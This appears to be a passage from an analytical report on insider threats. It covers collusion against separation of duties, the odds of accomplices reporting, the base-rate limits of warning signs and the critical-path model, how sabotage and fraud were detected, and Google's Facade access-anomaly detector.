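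Dividing the losses by the number of people makes the increase look less dramatic. For two perpetrators, $125,000 comes to $62,500 each, hardly more than the $55,000 for one. For exactly three, $324,000 would be $108,000 each, but for a group of six it would be $54,000. (This is only a rough comparison, since dividing a median is not the same as finding the median share.)

In the RAND cases, insiders who worked with outsiders took the most on average, while insiders who conspired only with each other took less than those who acted alone. ACFE also found higher median losses when the co-conspirators were customers ($372,000) or vendors ($240,000) than when they were other employees ($200,000). An outside partner may affect the size of the loss more than a second insider does, though RAND's 12 insider conspiracies are too few to settle the question.

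A convincing test would compare frauds of the same type, committed by people of similar rank, at companies with similar controls. The published medians are not adjusted for these factors.

### How collusion defeats separation of duties

Suppose a company requires one employee to add new suppliers to its payment system, another to approve invoices and a third to release the money. A thief who can only approve invoices cannot pay himself, because he needs one colleague to add a false supplier and another to release the money. If both agree to help, the right person authorizes each step and the records look the same as those for an honest payment. The control fails because it depends on the three employees judging the payment independently.

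In a similar case from the RAND collection, eight employees at a US post office stole $104,500. Clerks took cash from their windows, and the supervisor who was meant to check their totals at the end of the day signed them as correct. In the thefts of military equipment, some of the thieves were in charge of the inventory. In another case, seven guards who collected coins from a city's parking meters stole more than $3 million over two years, and their on-site supervisors were involved.

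Insiders often conspired for reasons other than defeating a control. Hoffman and colleagues found that they needed one particular person's cooperation in only two of the 12 insider conspiracies, both at post offices. In most of the others, each insider could already reach what he wanted to steal, and the researchers thought the group mainly gave its members courage. They also reported that 78% of the organisations hit by insider conspiracies had not followed their own security measures, often because the conspirators were responsible for enforcing them. Many of these groups faced no working separation of duties.

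### Accomplices as witnesses

Every accomplice could report the plot. This seriously constrains anyone who needs staff to carry out a crime, but the constraint would weaken if an AI system could do the accomplices' work.

Suppose a plot needs three accomplices and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all three stay silent is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten accomplices, it falls to about 11%. The 20% figure is invented, and the result also depends on how the accomplices are related to each other and how the leader finds them.

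The assumption that accomplices decide independently whether to report is the least realistic one. They often share a boss, a workplace and a view of whether the theft is wrong, so if one is unlikely to report, the others probably are too. If each member has a 5% chance of reporting in half of all teams and a 35% chance in the other half, the average is still 20%, but the chance that three accomplices all stay silent rises to 57%. With ten accomplices it is 31%, almost three times what it would be if they decided independently. If either all the accomplices report or none do, the plot stays secret 80% of the time, however many there are.

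Recruiters also choose whom to ask. If they pick three people they trust, each with only a 5% chance of reporting, the probability that all three stay silent is 0.95³, or 86%. The RAND cases suggest recruiters do pick people they trust. In 19 of the 32 crimes that involved outsiders, the participants had known each other before they planned the crime. One supervisor at an armoured-car company hired his son under a false name, because the son had a criminal record, and the two then robbed one of the company's vehicles. CERT's Ambitious Leaders likewise recruited colleagues.

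Some people, however, refuse without telling anyone, so the recruiter has to approach more people. Suppose each person approached has a 50% chance of joining, a 30% chance of refusing quietly and a 20% chance of reporting. A quiet refusal leaves the recruiter where he was, so only joining and reporting affect the result. Among people who do one or the other, 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, join. The chance of recruiting three people before anyone reports is therefore 0.71³, or about 36%, assuming that nobody who joins or refuses talks later.

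| Assumption about the people approached | Chance that a plot with three accomplices stays secret |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 20% chance of reporting | 51% |
| Half the teams have a 5% chance per person, half 35% | 57% |
| All three report or none does | 80% |
| The recruiter picks people with a 5% chance each | 86% |
| 50% join, 30% refuse quietly and 20% report | 36% |

### Rings that lasted, and a colleague who backed out

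Some conspiracies have been far larger than the simple calculation predicts. At least 50 US Marines helped steal an estimated $500,000 worth of military equipment, which they sold to surplus stores. If each of 49 accomplices had an independent 20% chance of reporting the first Marine, the chance that none of them would do so was about 1 in 56,000. Case collections favour plots that got far enough to cause harm, but that bias can't explain this case, because there cannot have been tens of thousands of failed attempts on this scale. Either each Marine's chance of reporting was much lower than 20%, or their decisions were strongly linked.

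At one Federal Reserve Bank branch, 11 of the coin department's 16 employees belonged to a ring that stole more than $60,000 in coins and notes over two years. That is about $5,500 each, and Hoffman and colleagues thought many such thieves saw small, regular amounts as their due. When most of a department steals, a new recruit may see it as normal, and those who have already joined have their own thefts to hide. The branch had no supervisors and no background checks, and a routine audit discovered the losses. Ten of the 12 insider conspiracies went on for an extended period.

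A group that sells to outsiders depends on its customers, as well as its members, to keep quiet. *Overview of the Threat Posed by Insiders to Critical Assets* (Trzeciak and Mundie, 2013) describes seven employees of a motor vehicle department who sold more than 200 fake driving licences for over $1 million. One buyer was an undercover agent who claimed to be on the government's "No Fly" list.

Employees who refuse to join a plot may still fail to report it. A cargo agent at an international airline plotted with a second employee to steal $5 million in cash and nearly $1 million in jewels. The second employee backed out but accepted $10,000 to keep quiet, and the robbery went ahead. In another case, airline baggage handlers who smuggled cocaine intimidated coworkers who had heard about it. These coworkers did not collude, since they only knew about the crime, but they did not stop it either.

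None of RAND's 62 case summaries mentions a colleague who refused to join a plot and reported it, but this is weak evidence that such reports are rare. If someone reports a plot early enough, there may be no theft to investigate, and the employer may simply dismiss the plotter. A study of completed crimes is therefore least likely to include the most effective reports, and how likely an approached colleague is to speak up remains unknown.

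## Warning signs, and whether they predict anything

Colleagues may notice that something is wrong even if nobody asks them to join a plot. In the 2005 sabotage study, 80% of the insiders had worried someone before they attacked. To predict sabotage, however, an employer needs to know how often people who show warning signs go on to attack. That rate can be far lower, because most people who argue with coworkers or turn up late never sabotage anything.

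### Four kinds of precursor

A predisposition is something a person brings to the job, such as a violent temper, a drinking problem or a criminal record. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), also counted risky friends and relatives. They noted that two generations of Robert Hanssen's family had taken part in police corruption.

A stressor is an event, such as dismissal or demotion, that comes shortly before the harmful act. Shaw and Sellers used the word more broadly, for any event that takes effort to adjust to, which can include a welcome one such as a promotion.

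Concerning behaviour is conduct that worries other people at work, such as shouting at a supervisor or breaking security rules. The same habit can be classified differently depending on when it occurs. Shaw and Sellers treated heavy drinking as a predisposition if it occurred before someone joined the organisation, and as concerning behaviour if it occurred afterwards.

Technical preparation means taking steps towards the attack itself, such as creating a secret account or taking the only backup tapes. Of the four signs, it is probably the least likely to implicate a harmless employee, since few would do these things. But it is easy to miss, and Shaw and Sellers reported that planning was noticeable in only 37% of the cases in the Secret Service and CERT study of banking and finance.

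### From a sign to a list of suspects

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, and five of them will commit sabotage. If 80% of saboteurs show concerning behaviour beforehand, as in the 2005 study, four of the five will show it. If 5% of the other staff also show it, that adds about 500 people. A list of everyone who showed the behaviour would then have about 504 names, and only four of them, or 0.8%, would be future saboteurs.

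Only one of the roughly 9,500 people not on the list is a saboteur, so someone on the list is about 75 times as likely to commit sabotage as someone off it. But the odds that any particular person on the list is harmless are still 125 to 1.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of other staff who show the sign | Harmless people on the list | Share of the list who will commit sabotage |
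|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 0.05% |

In the last row the sign is worthless, because saboteurs and everyone else show it equally often. A study of saboteurs alone would still find that 80% of them had shown it, so an employer cannot tell from the 2005 study which row applies. That study counted conduct as ordinary as lateness, and over several years many more than 5% of a workforce would probably do something similar.

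Catching a larger share of the saboteurs hardly helps. If all five showed the sign, they would make up 1% of the list instead of 0.8%. The number of saboteurs, which is also invented, matters more. If the company had 50, about 7% of the people on the list would be saboteurs.

An employer could shorten the list by requiring two signs. In the 2005 study, 27% of the insiders took a technical step to prepare. Suppose 0.1% of harmless staff do something that looks similar, and the two signs occur independently. About one of the five saboteurs would show both signs, along with an average of about 0.5 harmless people. Roughly two-thirds of those flagged would then be saboteurs, but the employer would miss four of the five. A stricter test flags fewer innocent people but also catches fewer culprits, unless the new sign is both common among saboteurs and rare among everyone else.

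### The critical-path model

The best-known attempt to combine warning signs is the critical-path model of Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers. In the model, someone with a predisposition runs into stressors and starts to behave in ways that worry others. The organisation responds badly, perhaps by ignoring him or dismissing him abruptly, which makes a hostile act more likely. Treatment, good management or a decision to leave can stop this progression.

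Shaw and Stock's earlier account of the model, *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), includes a case that shows all four steps. The employee felt entitled to special treatment and blamed other people for his problems. His marriage was in trouble, and he thought a performance review had been unfair. He missed meetings and deadlines, and went over his supervisors' heads to the chief executive. Management underestimated how angry he was. While supposedly on vacation, he downloaded critical programming information and took it to a new job.

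The model is useful because it directs attention to what managers do, which an employer can change more easily than anyone's personality. It also discourages the search for a single type of offender. Shaw and Sellers acknowledged that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to commit insider acts, and that the ability to predict who will do so was "not well established".

Elsewhere in their article, they claimed more than the evidence supports. They wrote that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which studying only offenders cannot show. The database specialist in the 2005 study, who deleted data after her employer ignored her harassment complaints, seems a plausible exception. They also wrote that research had shown the steps to occur in roughly the expected order, citing an unpublished manuscript, but a few pages later they offered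 that order as a hypothesis to test.

The figures on stressors have the same weakness as the 80%. Shaw and Sellers cited a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review, a stressful work environment or problems with other people, before they gave a foreign government controlled or classified information. Most employees with a few years' service have probably experienced at least one of these. The same study found such events in 78% of cases before the insider's first communication with the foreign government. The percentage rose between that first communication and the disclosure, but it would have risen even if the events had no influence on spying, because the insiders had had more time for something to go wrong.

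The last step, a poor organisational response, is the hardest to test. Shaw and Stock included failing to notice the behaviour, investigate it, see what it meant or act on it, as well as acting in a way that made matters worse. After an attack, at least one of these will fit almost anything the employer did. Suppose a manager gave a difficult employee a month's counselling and the employee then wiped a server. A coder could record that the manager failed to see the danger, even though the same counselling would have counted as good management if the employee had calmed down.

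*Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* (Shaw, 2024) describes new categories of stressor, including mergers, redundancies and events that affect whole communities, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. It also adds immaturity to the model's predispositions. With these additions the model fits more of the known cases, but it also fits more harmless people, since nearly every employee had a community stressor in 2020.

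The 2015 article's most important claim for prediction is that very few employees in any organisation show all the factors. If so, the model could belong near the top of the table above, where a list of suspects is short enough to be useful. Shaw and Sellers gave no figure for how many employees show them all.

### Comparisons with people who did no harm

Shaw and Stock acknowledged in 2011 that there were "not yet controlled studies" of how many people with these characteristics go on to attack. The Pentagon later raised the practical question of how far the model's first step could be relied on when it asked PERSEREC, the research centre that keeps the database of American spies, whether to screen more job applicants for the model's predispositions.

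Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks, but concluded that large-scale screening would be premature. Some of the relevant traits, such as introversion and narcissism, are common, so screening for them would produce many false alarms. Most of the predispositions were identified in case studies, which cannot establish how strongly a trait is associated with attacks. The report's preface called the critical-path model "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model".

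People also hide warning signs, which the calculation above does not account for. Baweja and colleagues cited research in which 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distorted their answers to look like better candidates. Someone who joins an organisation intending to spy has more reason than most to do so.

A full test of the model would score a large group of employees, follow them over time, and compare the scores of those who later did harm with everyone else's. No such test appears to have been published. The model's developers have reported a pilot in which the average risk score was 14.8 for employees believed to be trustworthy, 27.0 for those referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders from archived cases.

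The differences are in the expected direction and look large. But investigators had already examined the offenders' lives, so their files probably contained more to score. Averages also don't show how many trustworthy employees scored as high as a typical offender, which an employer would need to know to place the model in the table. Shaw has reported that a 20-minute version of the scoring gives results close to those of a two-hour version. The shorter version is more convenient, but two tools built on the same model could give similar results and both be wrong. Shaw trains practitioners in the model and helped produce trademarked tools based on it, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing than another by its developers.

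*How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?* (Shaw, Payri and colleagues, 2013) gives a more detailed comparison for one sign, anger in emails. It sets a random sample of messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, against messages from known insiders, disgruntled employees and other groups, including people who were depressed or suicidal. Human raters scored each message on two scales, one for negative feeling and one for signs of insider risk, such as blaming others, feeling victimised or rehearsing an attack.

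Both scales distinguished the comparison groups from the Enron sample. In that sample, 20% of the emails contained low levels of negative feeling, and under 1% contained moderate or high levels. Fewer than 4% contained any sign of insider risk. Only 16.3% of the negative emails also contained such a sign, and the rest were ordinary complaints. Every email with a risk sign was negative to some degree, but this is to be expected because signs such as blame and victimisation are negative by nature.

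These results suggest that general grumbling is too common to be much use as a warning. *Sentiment Analysis Research*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, likewise describes general disgruntlement as not specific enough for mature insider-risk programmes. The narrower scale is better but still produces a lot of alarms. Judging by the percentages, about 3% of all the emails were negative and contained a risk sign. At that rate, an employee who sent 100 emails a week would trigger about three alarms a week.

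The study compared messages, however, and did not follow the people who wrote them, so it cannot show how many people who sent worrying emails later did harm. It also provides little evidence about insiders who keep quiet. Shaw and colleagues cited earlier work on workplace violence that distinguishes "howlers", who make threats, from "hunters", who plan without warning anyone and may be more dangerous. Only one of the 49 saboteurs in the 2005 study threatened the target directly, which suggests that many of them were closer to hunters.

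### Disgruntlement in 2005 and 2021

The 2005 study found that other people had perceived 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled. CERT's 2021 guide also gives the figure 57 for disgruntlement, but as a count of incidents. Gardner and colleagues listed the five most common stressors and five most common concerning behaviours in the corpus.

| Stressor | Incidents | Concerning behaviour | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
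| Termination | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 |
| Internal change of position | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 |
| Emerging financial problems | 33 | Theft of physical property | 50 |

The 57 incidents can't be converted to a percentage, because the guide does not report how many of the corpus's more than 3,000 incidents had enough information to judge whether the insider was disgruntled. The small count therefore doesn't show that disgruntlement has almost vanished.

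The mix of cases must explain part of the contrast. The 2005 sample consisted entirely of sabotage, while the corpus also includes much fraud and theft, which people often commit for money and without a grievance. But the mix cannot explain all of the difference. CERT's database already held 134 cases of sabotage in 2011. If others had perceived 57% of those insiders as disgruntled, sabotage alone would have supplied about 76 such incidents, more than the guide records for all types of crime combined.

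Missing information therefore probably explains much of the rest. The 2005 percentages left out cases without an answer. Information on later cases seems to have come more from public records, which often omit how the insider felt, as in the theft studies. The most frequent stressors in the guide are also the ones that leave written records. An employer knows when it fired someone, but may have no record that he had been bitter for a year.

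The coders may also have applied the label differently. Presumably far more than 57 of the 375 insiders who lost their jobs were unhappy about it. A coder who recorded a dismissal as a stressor may have seen no need to record disgruntlement as well, or may have recorded disgruntlement only when there was evidence that someone had remarked on it at the time. It is unclear from the guide's short list which rule CERT used. The low count is therefore weak evidence against the 2005 figure and no evidence that insiders have become more contented.

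### Hindsight in the coding

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. It affects coders before they count anything, because they have to decide which details of a person's life were warning signs. For example, they label a demotion a stressor only if an attack followed it.

Shaw and Sellers applied their model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. They listed his many personal and professional relationships with British officials as one of his predispositions. But an ambitious merchant in colonial Connecticut could hardly have avoided such relationships before the Revolution. They could have listed the same predisposition for George Washington, who had served alongside British officers in the 1750s.

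Some of the signs Shaw and Sellers listed would have been alarming even without hindsight. Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. Shaw and Sellers thought the attack would probably have been avoided if his employer or the organisation that handled his clearance had seen the police records. They may be right, but their judgement assumes that somebody would have picked those records out from all the others that came in.

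Someone who has already decided that a person is guilty may make the opposite error and read ordinary conduct as suspicious, as the FBI did with Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who was innocent.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the outcome. They would cut each file off before the harmful act, mix it with files on similar employees who did nothing, and have coders score them all without knowing which was which. The 2005 team could not do this because all its files were about attacks. Shaw and Sellers recognised the danger, and criticised inquiries that conclude afterwards that someone should have seen the "writing on the wall". They said people rarely miss an attack just because they ignored visible clues.

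### Support for staff

A warning sign may show that someone needs help even if it can't identify a saboteur. In the worked example, about 500 harmless people are on the list because they are missing work, quarrelling or doing badly. A manager can talk to people on the list about these problems without knowing which four might attack.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that each conversation costs $200 in staff time, or about $100,000 for the whole list, and that the conversations prevent one of the four attacks. In the 2005 study, 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, so preventing one attack would often save less than the conversations cost, although preventing one like the attack on the defence manufacturer would save a hundred times as much as they cost. The stronger reason to hold the conversations is that they may also help the other 500 people. The same reasoning rules out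 harsh measures. Interrogating everyone on the list would treat about 125 innocent people as suspects for each real attacker, and might create new grievances.

CERT's researchers have looked at whether treating employees better reduces insider incidents. A study that Gardner and colleagues date to 2016 compared how often incidents occurred with job engagement, connectedness at work and perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe that their organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. The guide reports that there tended to be less insider misbehaviour where staff felt better supported.

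Osterritter (2022), in a set of CERT slides titled *Understanding Insider Risk*, drew strong conclusions from this line of research. He stated that fair treatment, recognition and supportive supervisors reduce misbehaviour, and that monitoring and punishment alone can worsen the threat they are meant to reduce. He recommended combining the first approach, which he called positive deterrence, with ordinary security controls. The advice is sensible and agrees with the sabotage model, in which sanctions can make an angry employee angrier.

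A correlation does not show that support prevents incidents, though. An organisation that has just suffered several thefts may start searching bags and reading emails, which may make its staff feel less supported. Competent managers could also treat people well and close accounts on time, producing both more support and fewer incidents without one causing the other. A better test would introduce the supportive practices in some departments before others and compare what happened. Sabotage is too rare to measure this way, so researchers would have to count more common misconduct, as Baweja and colleagues suggested for psychological screening, and assume that whatever reduces it also reduces sabotage.

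Help can also fail if staff think it is surveillance. Baweja and colleagues warned that psychological screening might increase stigma and lead people to avoid treatment. In a 2024 article, Shaw advised security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a potential insider threat, and suggested, as a hypothesis, that suicidal thoughts may be a gateway to insider risk. Even if both points are correct, an employee who knows that the security team thinks this way has a good reason not to tell anyone at work that he is suicidal. An employer that wants troubled staff to come forward would have to keep most counselling records away from its security team, and accept that the team will occasionally miss something it would have wanted to know.

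## Which controls caught them

All the saboteurs in the 2005 study did some harm, so nothing their colleagues noticed beforehand stopped them. The case files record how investigators caught them. A control can prevent the act, reveal that harm is happening, identify the person responsible, or limit the damage.

*Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), the first report of the joint Secret Service and CERT study, describes an attack on a credit union by a system administrator it had dismissed. The credit union had disabled his account, but it left his remote access open and did not change the root password, which gives complete control of a system. He got back in and took the system down for three days. Changing the password could have prevented the attack. An alert about the remote login might have revealed it sooner, records of the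 login could have helped to identify him, and a spare system would have shortened the outage.

The case studies contain much more information about how harm was discovered and insiders were identified than about how to prevent attacks or limit damage. If a control stops an attack entirely, there is usually no case to study. Researchers recorded the victims' losses, but they could not observe how much a better-prepared victim would have lost in the same attack.

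### How the sabotage came to light

Keeney and colleagues found that 63% of the sabotage incidents were discovered because someone noticed an irregularity in the information or the system, and 42% because a system failed. Both happened in 10% of cases, so about 95% of the attacks were discovered through their effects. This is unsurprising, since most saboteurs wanted the victim to feel the harm, but it means that detection usually came too late to prevent the damage.

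People outside the security staff noticed 71% of the incidents. Customers noticed 24%, supervisors 20% and other staff 51%. These figures overlap because several people often noticed the same incident. Security specialists and system administrators noticed 22%. In some cases, administrators discovered the damage just as customers found they could not log in.

Ordinary staff greatly outnumber specialists, many of the employers were small, and anyone can see that a website is down, so these figures don't show that ordinary staff are better at spotting sabotage. In 92% of the cases where the insider had used a compromised account, there was no sign of suspicious activity on that account before the first attack. Either there was nothing for a monitoring system to find, or nobody had looked closely enough.

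Early detection did not always end an attack. One organisation hired a consultant to set up its network and did not remove his access to the administrator account when his contract ended. A new administrator noticed someone probing the network and tightened its security, but the consultant could still log in and compromised more accounts. It took several weeks to identify him.

### How investigators identified the insider

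Investigators identified 75% of the saboteurs through manual procedures alone and another 19% through both manual and automated ones. System logs helped in 70% of cases. These figures are compatible because a computer may record every login automatically, but someone still has to read and interpret the records.

Other evidence included the insider's network address (33%), phone records (28%), usernames (24%) and audits (13%). Remote access logs were the most useful logs, and investigators used them in 73% of the cases where logs helped. In the consultant's case, investigators followed the organisation's server logs to a remote connection, and the internet provider's records then led them to his home computer.

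In most cases investigators turned to the logs only after the harm was done. They succeeded even though 76% of the insiders had tried to hide their identity, their actions or both. Every case in the study has a known insider, so the sample leaves out attacks that investigators never traced, and the 70% is therefore not the chance that logs will identify a saboteur. Logs can also mislead, because many of the insiders deleted or altered records of their actions, and a username in a log may belong to a colleague whose account the insider used.

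Identifying an attacker after one attack may prevent another. Three weeks after losing his job, an application developer used a former coworker's password to get into the company's network, defaced its website and emailed customers their own usernames and passwords. The company investigated but failed to identify him, and about six weeks later he got in again, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 prices. He eventually went to prison for five months and had to pay $48,600 in restitution.

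### Detection in fraud cases

Fraud is harder to notice than sabotage because the thief wants everything to look normal. Two CERT studies give figures on how frauds were discovered. Randazzo and colleagues covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, 15 of them frauds. *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud in the U.S. Financial Services Sector* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 later frauds from Secret Service files. The table compares both with the sabotage study and ACFE's latest survey of fraud examiners.

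| Source | What it counted | How the harm came to light | Who noticed or reported it | Use of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney and colleagues | 49 acts of sabotage; percentages leave out cases without an answer | Irregularity 63%, system failure 42% (10% both) | People outside security 71%, including customers 24% | Helped to identify 70% |
| Randazzo and colleagues | 23 banking incidents: 15 frauds, 4 thefts of intellectual property, 4 acts of sabotage; percentages include cases without an answer | System failure or irregularity 26%, audit or monitoring 22% | People outside security 61%, including customers 35% | Helped to identify 74% |
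| Cummings and colleagues | 80 financial frauds, 13 of them with no malicious insider | Audit 41%, software 6% | Employees 54%, customers 30% | Used in the response in 20% |
| ACFE | 2,402 frauds, each the largest that an examiner had recently investigated | Tip 43%, internal audit 15%, management review 13% | Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% | – |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies calculated them differently. In the banking study, logs helped to identify the insider in 17 of the 23 incidents, or 74%, but information on this point was available for only 18. The sabotage study counted only incidents with such information, and by that method the banking figure would be 94%. Logs may have worked better in the banking cases because 78% of them involved authorised users with active accounts, whereas more than half of the saboteurs had no authorised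 access and many used someone else's account.

In one of the banking cases, a credit card account manager changed the address on a customer's account, had a new card sent to himself and withdrew cash with it. He then restored the original address. A loss prevention administrator noticed suspicious transactions and traced them to him, and the audit logs had recorded the changes.

The sources in the table differ most on audits and tips. Auditing was the most common detection method in the 2012 study, at 41%, while ACFE put internal audit at 15% and tips at 43%. The type of victim does not explain the difference, since tips were also the most common method among the banks and financial firms in ACFE's survey, at 40%.

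Definitions probably explain part of the difference. ACFE asked how each fraud first came to light, so a fraud found by an audit that began with a customer's complaint should count as a tip, but someone coding a case file could easily record it as an audit. Also, nearly all the insider cases in the 2012 study ended in a conviction, and frauds found by audit may be more likely to end in court because audits produce the sort of documents prosecutors need.

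The share of frauds found by tips seems stable. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also put it at 43%, and tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but repeating a survey among members of the same profession does not remove its biases. Software seems to have found few of the cases in either fraud source. It found 6% in the 2012 study, and automated monitoring found at most 5% in ACFE's latest survey.

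Detection was often slow. The frauds in the 2012 study lasted almost 32 months on average before the victim found them. Those by managers lasted 33 months and those by other staff 18. In ACFE's survey, the median duration was 7 months for frauds found by automated monitoring, 12 for those found through tips and 24 for those the victim learned of from the police. Monitoring may well speed up detection, but it may also be best suited to kinds of fraud that are quick to find by any method.

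Someone has to act on the problems a control reveals. A currency trader in the banking study lost his employer over $600 million between 1997 and 2002 while appearing to be one of its most successful traders. Randazzo and colleagues thought it nearly impossible for the auditors to detect what he was doing, yet the auditors did raise concerns with his supervisor, who also managed the auditing department. They were told to stop, in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

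### Limiting the damage

Backups are the main control of this kind in the sabotage cases, but the files mostly describe cases where they were missing. One company let the lead developer of a critical program keep the only copy of its source code. After the company cut his pay and demoted him, he wiped his laptop. The company needed several months to recover the code from him and could not update the program in the meantime. In another case, the insider was responsible for the backups and deleted data he knew had no other copy. Some organisations had to bargain with the insider to get their information back.

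Keeney and colleagues advised organisations to test their backups regularly and protect them from theft and alteration. Backups have an advantage over trying to predict who will attack, because they help whoever deleted the data and why, even if it was an accident. It is harder to say how much loss they prevent, because a company that restores its files in an afternoon has less reason to call the police, so its case is less likely to reach researchers.

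### Where CERT's recommendations come from

CERT's guides give employers advice based on these cases. The first edition, in 2005, contained 12 recommended practices, and the number has since grown to 22. The practices include changing passwords when people leave, separating duties, monitoring privileged users and dealing with problems at work before they get worse.

For each case, CERT asked how the victim could have prevented the attack or at least detected it earlier, according to *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012). If an administrator got in with a shared password that nobody had changed, the lesson is to change shared passwords. If a programmer released destructive code on his own authority, the company should require a second person to approve changes.

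CERT studied organisations that had already suffered an attack and inferred from the missing controls what would have helped. It did not compare organisations that were given a control with others that were not, as a trial would. Silowash and colleagues state that the original 12 practices "would have prevented or detected" the malicious activity in the 150 original cases. The 2005 sabotage report is more cautious, and mostly says that a measure "may" or "might" have helped.

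The inference is strong when the control would have removed a step that the insider is known to have taken. For example, someone who logged in with an old shared password could not have done so if the employer had changed it. But he might not have given up, since nearly a third of the saboteurs got in even though their employers had closed their access.

The cases support much weaker inferences about practices such as training and formal grievance procedures. A case file cannot show whether an angry employee would have calmed down if the company had offered him a hearing. These practices may still be worthwhile, but the cases do little more than suggest it.

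Counting how often sabotaged employers lacked a control doesn't show whether lacking it made sabotage more likely. Unchanged shared passwords were common among these employers, but they may have been just as common among employers that nobody attacked.

Gardner and colleagues call the current recommendations "evidence-based", which is fair in that they come from thousands of real incidents, but the phrase does not mean that organisations which follow the guide have been shown to suffer fewer attacks. The recommendations can also be hard to follow. Silowash and colleagues note that a small organisation may have too few IT staff to separate their duties.

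### Which controls have been tested

Some of the recommendations have more support than this. CERT compared incidents with how well supported employees felt, but found only a correlation. It has also developed prototypes of technical controls and criteria for testing insider-threat tools. Such work can show whether a tool functions properly, but not whether employers that use it suffer less harm.

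ACFE's survey, which covers the most controls, compares median losses in organisations with and without each of 18 controls. All 18 were associated with lower losses and faster detection. For example, the median loss was $70,000 in organisations that used proactive data monitoring and $150,000 in those that did not. For surprise audits, the figures were $74,000 and $149,000.

ACFE accurately describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, but elsewhere in the report it claims that having a control reduced losses by an average of 37%. The survey can't establish that the controls caused the reduction. For example, the median loss was $100,000 at organisations with a code of conduct and $200,000 at those without one, about the same proportional gap as for surprise audits. A written code is unlikely to halve what thieves take. Organisations without one, only 12% of the sample, probably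 lack many other controls too.

Better detection can also make losses look smaller without reducing them. Suppose ten companies have data monitoring and ten do not, and in each group five suffer a $10,000 theft and five a $200,000 theft. If the companies without monitoring never notice the small thefts, examiners will report only the five large ones, with a median of $200,000. With monitoring, they will report all ten, with a median of $105,000. The monitored companies seem to lose about half as much, although both groups lost the same amount.

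A bank with hundreds of branches could test surprise audits by introducing them at randomly chosen branches and comparing losses there with losses at the other branches over several years. Fraud is common enough for this to work. Sabotage is rarer, so a similar trial would need far more organisations, and employers will probably have to keep relying on case studies and common sense for that crime.

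### Google's Facade

Software can also look for unusual behaviour as it happens. Both of the early Secret Service and CERT reports described the tools then available as expensive to operate and "only minimally effective". Google has since built a detector, in use there since 2018, that appears to do much better. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Facade*. Nearly all of them worked at Google, so its own developers evaluated the system.

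Facade estimates whether a particular person would normally open a particular document, database table or internal web page. It does not read the contents. It represents each resource by the people who have used it, weighted by how often they used it, and each employee by facts such as their type of job, the people they meet, the people whose code they review and the colleagues who share their manager.

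Two neural networks convert these descriptions into lists of numbers, one for the resource and one for the employee. Training adjusts the networks so that the two lists are similar when the access is normal. The less similar they are, the higher the anomaly score.

A detector like this usually needs many examples of real attacks, and Google had very few. Its engineers instead treated the company's past activity as normal and created artificial anomalies by mixing up who had opened what. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a circuit diagram, the system learns from those two real pairs and from two invented ones, Alice with the diagram and Bob with the budget. Training used ten invented pairs for each real one. Some invented pairs are reasonable, for instance when the two people do the same job, but with enough data these errors should not affect the ranking.

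Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, an ideal version of this method ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access given this kind of employee) ÷ P(access by anyone)

Suppose that one in 10,000 accesses at a company involves a set of chip designs. For hardware engineers the figure is one in 100, which is 100 times the company-wide rate, so the lift is 100. For payroll staff it is one in a million, so the lift is 0.01. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. Opening a rarely used file is therefore not suspicious if the person would be expected to open it.

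Facade's main achievement is its low rate of false alarms. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003%. In a company that logs 10 million events a day, that rate would produce 30 false alarms daily, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%. When Facade combines each person's activity over a longer period, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of users a day. In a workforce of 100,000, 0.01% is ten people, the engineers' limit for daily investigations.

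A low false-alarm rate means little on its own, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict threshold makes the system miss more attacks, but they accepted this because analysts who receive thousands of false alarms soon stop reading them. Any warning sign has the same problem when offenders are rare.

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees volunteered to play malicious insiders for two weeks under supervision. The organisers asked them to look outside their normal work for sensitive information about a media platform, a hardware product, AI research or security research, but did not tell them which files to look for. The volunteers used their own accounts, took nothing out of the company and wrote reports afterwards. Investigators matched the reports to 980 logged events, and the engineers tested whether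 Facade could distinguish these from all other activity at Google. They had trained the model on a year of data ending 90 days before the exercise.

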